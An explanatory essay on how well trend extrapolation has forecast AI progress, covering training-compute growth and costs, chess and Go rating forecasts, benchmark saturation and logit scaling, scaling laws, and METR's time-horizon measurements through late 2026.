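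At the 2018 rate of one doubling every 3.4 months, training compute would grow about 11.5 times a year, or 2.4 million times over six years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown only about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. Growth of 5 times a year comes to about 15,600 times over six years, so the 2018 rate would have overshot by a factor of about 150, or between about 50 and 580 across Epoch AI's interval.

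That comparison involves only growth rates. A forecaster in 2018 would probably have started from AlphaGo Zero, which used roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and expected a run of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2023. The largest model of that year, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), so the forecast would have been about ten thousand times too high. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other systems of its time, and a trend line that starts from an unusually high point gives forecasts that are too high.

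Two papers warned that the growth in training compute would become too expensive to sustain. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, calculated within months that the growth could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy changed drastically, because the cost of the largest experiments was rising much faster than computing was getting cheaper. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, estimated that by 2026 a model on the 2018 trend line would cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States.

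They were right that the trend could not last, but money doesn't explain why it ended so early. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, then the largest language model, with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what AlphaGo Zero had used three years earlier. The computing cost several million dollars, and large companies could easily have spent more. A likelier explanation is that much of the early growth came from a one-time change. Researchers trained AlexNet on two graphics processors, and over the next five years they learned to use hundreds at a time. After that, growth required buying more hardware.

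*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems, many more than Amodei and Hernandez had, and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, or quadrupled every year. This estimate has held up much better. Extrapolating at this rate from GPT-3 in mid-2020 gives about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025. That month Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

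The close match for Grok 4 is only one data point, and the first two years of that five-year span fell within the data that Sevilla and colleagues had fitted. Still, their estimate came much closer than the 2018 estimate, though both teams used the same method on the same quantity. The later team had more systems over a longer period, so one exceptional model had less effect on the slope.

### The spending behind the trend

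Training compute grows because companies spend more and because each dollar buys more computing. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. If compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, the computing each dollar buys must grow by a factor of about 1.4, which is close to the dashboard's separate estimate of 1.49 for chip price-performance. On a logarithmic scale, more than three-quarters of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Extrapolating the compute trend therefore mostly means assuming that companies' spending will keep growing at this rate.

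MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that hardware efficiency was the main constraint on AI for seventy years, and that heavy investment made such a difference in the past decade only because chips had already become cheap enough. The group expects hardware to keep improving steadily, but thinks investment cannot keep growing at its recent pace unless AI brings dramatic and sustained economic growth.

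The cost of the single most expensive run may already be rising more slowly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, in inflation-adjusted dollars. The highest cost has risen from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions. It has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, whereas growth of 3.5 times a year would have raised it about 65-fold. Either the biggest runs have fallen behind the wider trend or the database lacks the most expensive recent ones. The cost estimates are also uncertain because they spread the price of the hardware over its working life.

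Epoch AI has identified two physical limits that could slow growth in training compute even if funding continues. One is the length of training runs. It finds that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. At the current pace they will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If compute were growing 5 times a year and runs stopped getting longer, growth would slow to about 3.6 times a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

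The other limit is the supply of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. The leading laboratories can increase their computing power faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend largely on total production. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production much further would take dramatic economic changes. If chip supply limited the growth of training compute to 2.5 times a year for six years, an extrapolation at 5 times a year would be 64 times too high.

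### The falling price of a fixed ability

As the largest models have become more expensive to train, a given level of performance has become much cheaper to buy. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

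*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), a summary of the report, describes the 13-fold annual fall in the price of a fixed ability as six times faster, on a logarithmic scale, than the fall in the price of compute. Over three years, that rate makes a fixed ability about 2,200 times cheaper, while chips that improve by 49% a year make a fixed computation only 3.3 times cheaper. Better hardware therefore explains little of the fall, and a forecaster who extrapolated only hardware prices would have missed most of it. The rest of the fall must come from other changes, such as smaller models that perform as well as older large ones and software that runs them more efficiently.

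Rates of decline also vary widely around the average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats one of the report's examples, the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in advanced science. OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about $0.30 a question in January 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004 in mid-2026, a fall of about 725-fold in under 18 months. At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about 40-fold.

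Earlier estimates vary even more. An overview from Epoch AI has prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the performance level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another team's estimates of 24.5 times a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2 times on another. With such a range, a price forecast depends more on the choice of benchmark and score than on the curve-fitting method.

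Users' bills may not fall even when the price of a given level of performance does. *The Price of Progress* also reports that the price of running the newest frontier models has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Either price could be called "the price of AI", but a forecast that AI will become cheap is right for someone who wants last year's performance and may be wrong for someone who always wants the best.

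### Training runs that nobody can count

The series for training compute is incomplete in 2026 because most leading companies don't publish the figures. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had an estimate of training compute. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including all those from 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon (the length of task an AI can complete) measured by METR, so a forecaster would have seven data points for relating the two.

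Costa's sample is incomplete, and which models are missing matters more than how many. A forecaster could ignore the gaps if they were random, but they depend on who made the model and when, and many of the strongest models are missing. A curve fitted to the remaining points describes the companies that disclose enough for an estimate, and their training compute may have grown at a different rate from that of other companies.

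The largest single runs may not have grown much lately. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each of OpenAI's main GPT models had been about 100 times larger than the one before. On that trend, GPT-5, released in 2025, would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Instead, GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but checking this requires a figure from OpenAI or a reliable outside estimate.

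Epoch AI's overview is undated, but it links to polling data from July 2026 and still lists Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing 5 times a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. There may be a larger run that outsiders don't know about.

Anthropic provided rare evidence on training compute in December 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's chief science officer, that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than a fifth of Grok 4's total. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes post-training and that many of the models used considerably less.

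Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that the initial training of one family of these models used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He replied that he now thought it had used about half as much hardware as he had assumed, and perhaps a different number format, which changes what a FLOP count means. Nesov also pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of the models, so its strongest ones may have used more. Nesov, a careful outsider, was therefore probably wrong by a factor of three or more about models already on sale, and outsiders can still only guess at the compute used for the strongest models.

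According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's total compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this money pays for serving customers and for experiments. Epoch AI finds that final training runs make up a minority of research computing costs at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the three developers for which it has figures. If experiments and post-training now produce more of the progress, the size of the final run is a worse measure of a company's effort than it was in 2020.

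The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US framework issued in January 2025 set a threshold of 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed these thresholds. They assumed that AI computing would grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, a weighted average of the historical rate of 6.3 and another researcher's modelled rate of 3.4. They gave the modelled rate three times the weight of the historical one, a choice they describe as subjective. Their median forecast is 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

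Epoch AI extrapolated the same kind of count and expected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A constant growth rate between those figures gives about 100 at the end of 2028, well inside Kumar and Manning's interval. The 2027 forecast is nearly due, but missing data will make it hard to grade. The count includes only models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, so it could be low because companies trained fewer large models or because they disclosed less about them. Anthropic's statement suggests that any shortfall would be at least partly due to companies training fewer large models.

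Other measurements could fill part of the gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. OpenAI had released its own a month earlier. Loss measures the result of pretraining rather than the compute used, so it can show progress even when a company hides the size of its runs. But it doesn't include what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a main part of post-training.

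The two companies published these curves as part of a discussion about slowing down. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories agree on common limits for loss and other measurements, and stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Nesov says that Anthropic has also put off a pretraining run until January 2027. If companies hold back voluntarily, the size of the largest run will depend on agreements and safety tests as well as on money and chips, and the data since 2012 cannot show how much difference that will make.

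*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists compute trends among the forecasting inputs with a genuine predictive signal, because they follow from hardware economics. That reasoning fits the price of chips, which has improved for decades across many manufacturers and buyers. It fits the size of the largest training run less well, since a handful of companies decide it and most of them no longer report it. Forecasters can still extrapolate chip sales and company spending, which outsiders can estimate, to set an upper limit on training compute. But that limit has become looser as companies use more of their computing power to run experiments and serve customers.

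## Game ratings and benchmark scores

Chess offers the fullest test of forecasts about machine performance, because people and programs share one rating scale and forecasters used both trend extrapolation and qualitative prediction to estimate when a computer would beat the world champion.

### Chess

In a 1957 banquet speech to operations researchers, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would become chess champion within ten years. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) published the forecast with the proviso "unless the rules bar it from competition". In 1966, MIT's MacHack-6 became the first program to play as well as an average tournament player. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, almost thirty years after the deadline, and Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. The match was not for the official title,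 as *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) pointed out, but the proviso about the rules covers that.

Later forecasters could work from ratings. The World Chess Federation adopted the Elo rating system in the early 1970s. Under that system, a player rated *x* points above an opponent should take a share of the points equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

That comes to 76% for a 200-point lead and 95% for a 500-point lead.

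By the 1980s there were enough ratings of chess programs to extrapolate a trend. David Levy, an International Master, had bet in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1973 he said that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, according to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. In 1986 he extended the ratings that programs had achieved between 1967 and 1985, and the trend reached world-champion level in 1994, three years too early. When a 1989 poll asked 43 computer scientists and strong players for the year, Levy answered 2014, a much worse forecast than his extrapolation. A Usenet discussion, Phelps (1993), *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, summarizes both forecasts.

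The second extrapolation was based on search depth. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990), Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues projected the strength of the successor to Deep Thought, the chess program they had built. Since the 1970s, each extra ply, or half-move, that chess programs searched had added about 200 points to their ratings. Searching one ply deeper means examining about six times as many positions, so a machine 1,000 times faster could search almost four plies deeper (6^3.9 ≈ 1,000) and gain nearly 800 points. That would raise Deep Thought's rating of about 2600 to about 3400, 500 points above Kasparov's record. They thought the machine might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

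Deep Blue arrived five years later and searched about 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the planned speed. The same formula gives a rating of about 3200 at that speed. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* estimated Deep Blue's strength at 2850, give or take 190, from the quality of its moves in the 1997 match. A 500-point lead should have brought Deep Blue about 5.7 of the 6 points, but it took 3.5. Within weeks of publication, Hsu had called the 3400 figure "simple minded extrapolation" in another Usenet thread, Alliot (1990), *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*.

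The weak point was the assumption that each additional ply added 200 rating points. Ken Thompson had measured this gain in the early 1980s by playing his program Belle against itself at different depths, but a follow-up experiment found diminishing returns beyond seven plies. Hans Berliner, whose team built the rival machine Hitech, also ran self-play experiments but, unlike Hsu, expected that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Regan places Deep Blue's strength between the two projections. The teams disagreed about whether the relation between depth and rating would remain linear at depths that no machine had yet reached, and neither team had data to settle the question.

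| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Forecast | Error against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Judgement | By 1967 | 30 years early |
| Levy | 1986 | Ratings, 1967–85 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Levy | 1989 | Judgement | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Poll of 43 (median) | 1989 | Judgement | About 2000 | 3 years late |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Rating points per ply | 1992 | 5 years early |
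| Robert Hyatt | 1993 | Judgement | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

Hyatt, who wrote the champion program Cray Blitz, had forecast 2000 in the 1989 poll. He changed his forecast to a later date after years of trying to teach a program when an isolated passed pawn is a strength or a weakness. Knowing the difficulties in detail made his forecast worse. Kasparov made the same kind of mistake in January 1988, when he said no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

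Both extrapolations were within five years of the actual date, but the table makes them look better than it should, because they were made seven to eleven years before the event and Simon's forecast was made forty years before it. The median forecast in the 1989 poll, made about as far ahead as the extrapolations, missed by no more than Levy's extrapolation did.

The errors also depend on what counts as overtaking the champion. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the top machine rating on the Swedish computer-chess list passed the top human rating only in 2006. The list covers programs on standard hardware, so it leaves out special machines like Deep Blue. By that criterion, Levy's line was twelve years early, and the mean answer in the 1989 poll, 2005, was one year early. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best program's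 rating rose in a roughly straight line from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of ordinary progress, and part of it came from a change of test hardware.

### Go

Go programs improved less evenly. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in their ratings and expected them to pass the best humans in about four years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016, about a year later than Yamashita expected. But progress had slowed before then, and anyone who refitted the line in 2015 would probably have predicted a later date than Yamashita had. AlphaGo then rose above the recent trend. Brundage (2016) reports in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that after AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, the president of the British Go Association spoke of a "large, sudden jump in strength".

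Some of the jump came from more hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts an event played on two-core laptops in November 2014 on the same graph as AlphaGo's match of October 2015, which used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors. But hardware can't explain all of it. In *performance trends in ai*, srconstantin (2017) notes that in the AlphaGo team's own tests, exponential growth in hardware produced at most linear growth in Elo. AlphaGo also used neural networks to choose moves and judge positions, and a curve fitted to older programs couldn't predict the effect of that change.

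### Why a percentage score can't follow a straight line

Most AI systems don't play rated games, so researchers compare them on benchmarks, which usually give a percentage score. One of the best known, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from professional and academic subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% in September 2020, when the test appeared, and the best model of June 2022 scored 68%. A straight line through those scores rises 24 percentage points every 21 months. It reaches 92% in March 2024 and 116% in December 2025, above the maximum possible score of 100%.

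Scores on a test tend to follow an S-curve. They rise slowly while models can answer only the easiest questions, quickly while many questions of middling difficulty come within reach, and slowly again when only the hardest remain. The logit transform straightens such a curve. For a score *p*, written as a fraction,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of 44% is −0.24 and the logit of 68% is 0.75, a rise of about 1.0 in 21 months. Adding another 1.0 gives a logit of 1.75, or 85%, for March 2024. Adding 1.0 again gives 94% for December 2025, and later extrapolated scores approach 100% without reaching it.

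Applying a logit transform to benchmark scores prevents forecasts below 0% or above 100%, but it doesn't ensure that the slope is right. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, a year earlier than predicted by extrapolating the logit trend.

Faulty questions lower a benchmark's real ceiling. In 2024 Aryo Gema and other researchers rechecked a sample of MMLU and estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. If a perfect model were marked wrong on all of these questions, it would score about 93.5%, and GPT-4 had already reached 92% of that maximum. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% would take a run of scores stuck at 92% as a sign that AI had stalled, when the test was saturated, meaning it could no longer tell good models apart. A score well above the real ceiling is also a warning sign, since a model can match a wrong key by having seen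 it in training.

### The 2021 forecasting contest

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid skilled forecasters at the company Hypermind to predict the best scores as of June 2022 on MMLU and on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The results are on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

| Test | Score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
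| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The forecasters considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. On the logit scale, they expected about half of the actual rise on MMLU and about a quarter of the actual rise on MATH. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH.

Nobody had a proper series of scores to extrapolate, because the tests were less than a year old. One can still draw a line for MMLU by assuming that GPT-2, OpenAI's model of February 2019, would have scored 25%, the result of guessing among four answers. Extended through GPT-3 in May 2020, the line reaches about 76% in June 2022. That is 8 points too high, compared with 11 points too low for the forecasters, but the line rests on one real score and one assumed one.

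For MATH the only available trend was in model size, and it was nearly flat. The test's creators calculated that, if scores kept rising with size at the same rate, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. Google's Minerva scored 50% with 540 billion, or 5.4 × 10^11. Google had trained it on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its reasoning step by step, and chose the most common answer from many attempts. The test's creators had written that progress would need better algorithms and not only larger models. They were right, but this did not mean a long wait. Trained judgement was slightly less accurate than a crude trend line on one test and more accurate than one on the other, though both methods failed badly on MATH.

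Steinhardt did better the next year. The actual MATH score for July 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast range and the MMLU score at the 66th, both close to the middle. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still guessed too low.

OpenAI's o1 scored above 90% on both MMLU and MATH in September 2024. The two tests no longer separate the best models and are now useful mainly as a historical record.

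### What scaling laws predict

Training loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text, is far more regular than test scores. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan found that loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, when developers choose the size of the model well. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relation is a straight line across many orders of magnitude.

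OpenAI later used a law of this kind, with a constant added, to predict GPT-4's final loss before the model finished training. The company fitted the curve to small models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate. The same method predicted GPT-4's score on a set of coding problems. Extrapolation would have given the wrong direction on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it happened to turn out. Larger models had been doing worse on that test, and GPT-4 reversed the decline.

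Loss is a poor guide to which abilities a model will have at a given size. In 2022 Jason Wei and other researchers, mostly at Google, collected dozens of tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

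Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that the jumps mostly came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time answers 0.6% of the questions correctly. At 80% per digit it answers 11% correctly, and at 95% it answers 60% correctly. The score seems to jump from near zero even though the accuracy per digit rises smoothly. When the Stanford researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became gradual increases.

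Defenders of emergence replied that the jump in exact answers is what matters in practice, because people who need a sum done want the right total. Some tasks also show sharp changes under smoother scoring. The Stanford result still supports extrapolation, since it means a forecaster who tracks the right underlying quantity can see an ability coming. But the forecaster has to know in advance what that quantity is and how many steps must all go right, and for most real jobs nobody knows either.

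### When one benchmark replaces another

When a test saturates, a new one has to replace it, and a long trend must then join scores from different tests. Costa, whose August 2026 audit found few systems with both compute and time-horizon figures, also checked two of these joins. The method is to fit a line from old scores to new ones, using systems with results on both versions. If the slope is 1, the new test is harder or easier by a constant amount, and a forecaster can shift the old series to match. If not, the new test also stretches or compresses the differences between systems.

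The slope between AI systems' time horizons on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time-horizon suite is 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. One doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to 1.21 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of 7 months becomes 5.8 months with no change in the AI systems. Only seven systems had results on both versions.

The relationship between scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, depends on the scale. Across six systems tested on both, the slope is 0.98 on the logit scale, which looks like a constant shift, but 1.31 in percentage points. Near the top of MMLU, a few points separate systems that lie much further apart on MMLU-Pro. The logit scale allows for this compression, which is a reason to prefer it but not proof that it is right. Costa calculates that with six systems, one could reliably detect only slopes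 that differ from 1 by about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 systems. MMLU-Pro also has more answer options and demands more reasoning, so the two tests may not measure quite the same thing.

### Does capability have a scale?

Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research group Forethought, makes the more basic objection that forecasters need a scale with equal units to say that AI is speeding up, or that one model was a bigger advance than another. Temperature has such a scale, because the step from 10 to 11 degrees is the same size as the step from 30 to 31. A test score shows that one model is better than another but not by how much, just as scoring six out of ten instead of four doesn't make someone 50% better at mathematics.

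Statistical adjustment doesn't remove the problem, Lewis argues. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines about fifty benchmarks with a model in which a system's score depends on the gap between its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the S-curve that undoes the logit, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. The equal units of *C* depend on the choice of that curve, and other curves could fit about as well but would space the systems differently. Benchmark designers also aim new tests at tasks that current models do poorly. Lewis suggests that the apparent acceleration of 2024 may partly reflect a wave of new reasoning tests that separated models more sharply than older tests did.

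The same results can also look steady or explosive depending on the scale. Epoch AI's index rises in nearly a straight line, while METR's time horizon rises exponentially. Lewis shows that the horizon is close to an exponential function of the share of tasks a model completes. If the horizon were a direct measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. srconstantin noted in 2017 that exponentially growing Atari scores would similarly be roughly linear in Elo.

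Lewis is right about claims such as "twice as capable" and about much of the talk of acceleration, but many forecasts don't need equal units. If a forecaster predicts that a program will outrate the best human by 1994, or that a model will score 85% by March 2024, whether the prediction comes true is the same on any scale that keeps the systems in order. The choice of scale matters only when the forecaster extends a straight line, and past data can test that choice. On MMLU, a straight line fitted to percentages gave 92% for March 2024, while one fitted to logits gave 85%. With a long series, a forecaster can hide the last few years, extend a line on each scale and keep the scale that predicted those years better. Elo passes this test in chess, even though nobody can say whether going from 1500 to 1600 takes the same gain in skill as going from 2700 to 2800.

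This reply applies only while a test can still separate the leading systems. Chess programs were rated on one scale for decades, but MMLU separated the leading models for only about four years, which leaves very little data to withhold for checking a forecast. Lewis advises arguing about specific questions with evidence relevant to each, such as security incidents for cyber risk, and treating economic figures as the least bad general measure.

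## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can complete

In March 2025 METR proposed the time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work, a more familiar unit than a percentage score. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, often seem able to do each step of a job but fail to string many steps together. If so, a task's length should be a fair guide to its difficulty.

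According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people have constantly posted the resulting graph on social media, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. Forecasters also use it to predict when AI research will be automated. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use it to forecast superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

### How METR measures a time horizon

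For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of up to 30.

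The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length *t* is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. The researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no human times.

Next, they ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and scored each attempt automatically as a pass or a fail. They plotted each agent's success rate against task length and fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

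p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, h · (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, five times shorter. Then *β* is about 0.86, and the curve gives the agent a 36% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 12% chance of completing a twenty-hour task.

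Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. By extending the line, they projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

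"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" expressed more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single model's time horizon. If the suite contained unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, and the trend line would move up without getting steeper.

METR (2026) explains that a horizon of five hours means an AI agent can replace five hours of human labour with a 50% success rate. The figure is often misread as the length of time an AI can work alone, but agents usually finish much faster than people.

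### The 2025 line and later results

METR's first big revision, in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time over the whole period barely changed, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Some of this came from remeasuring old models, as METR lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. But growth had sped up on both the old and new sets of tasks.

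Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. When METR published the original trend, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with a horizon of about one hour. Doubling every 207 days from there gives 3.2 hours in February 2026, so the estimate for Opus 4.6 was nearly four times the extrapolated value. The extrapolation would have reached 12 hours only in March 2027. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is above 3.2 hours.

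By June METR could no longer give an upper limit, because it had too few hard tasks to find the limit of Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

On 20 November METR published another revision, with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The table shows how far a task length of one hour in February 2025 would have grown by that date at this rate and at three rates from the original paper.

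| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Original fit, 2019–2025 | 8 hours |
| 166 days | Fast end of the original interval | 14 hours |
| 143 days | Original tasks, 2024 models only | 22 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 55 hours |

After 21 months, the original line was therefore too low by a factor of between six and seven. The published interval would not have prepared a forecaster for this, because it reflected how much the fitted rate depended on the choice of tasks but not the chance that the rate would change. Kwa and colleagues had noticed signs of a change, since o3 was already well above the long-run trend, but the evidence came from only a few models.

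Kwa and colleagues fitted six years of data, and the growth sped up. This is the opposite of the 2018 mistake about training compute, when Amodei and Hernandez fitted a short, steep stretch of data and the growth then slowed. A longer series makes a forecast less sensitive to outliers, but it also gives weight to years when developers were doing something different.

Forecasts based on causal reasoning were not clearly better than trend extrapolation. The LessWrong contributor ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly compelling arguments that larger training runs and more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. METR measured GPT-5, released that month, at little more than two hours. Opus 4.6 reached eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than those arguments suggested and about nine months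 before the original trend line would have reached it, in November 2026.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, also based its forecast on what was driving growth. It estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November figure is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

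### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the leading AI model would have a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Her extrapolation was careful and already allowed for some acceleration, but it quickly went out of date.

Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. With the horizon now at 12 hours, the median forecast of 24 hours would be right only if the horizon doubled just once in almost eleven months. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra called this no longer very plausible and guessed more than 100 hours instead. At METR's November rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 12 hours in February would reach about 94 hours at the end of December, much closer to the revised guess than to the original median.

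Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and relied partly on simpler evidence. The suite contained 19 software engineering tasks that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the agents had very precise specifications.

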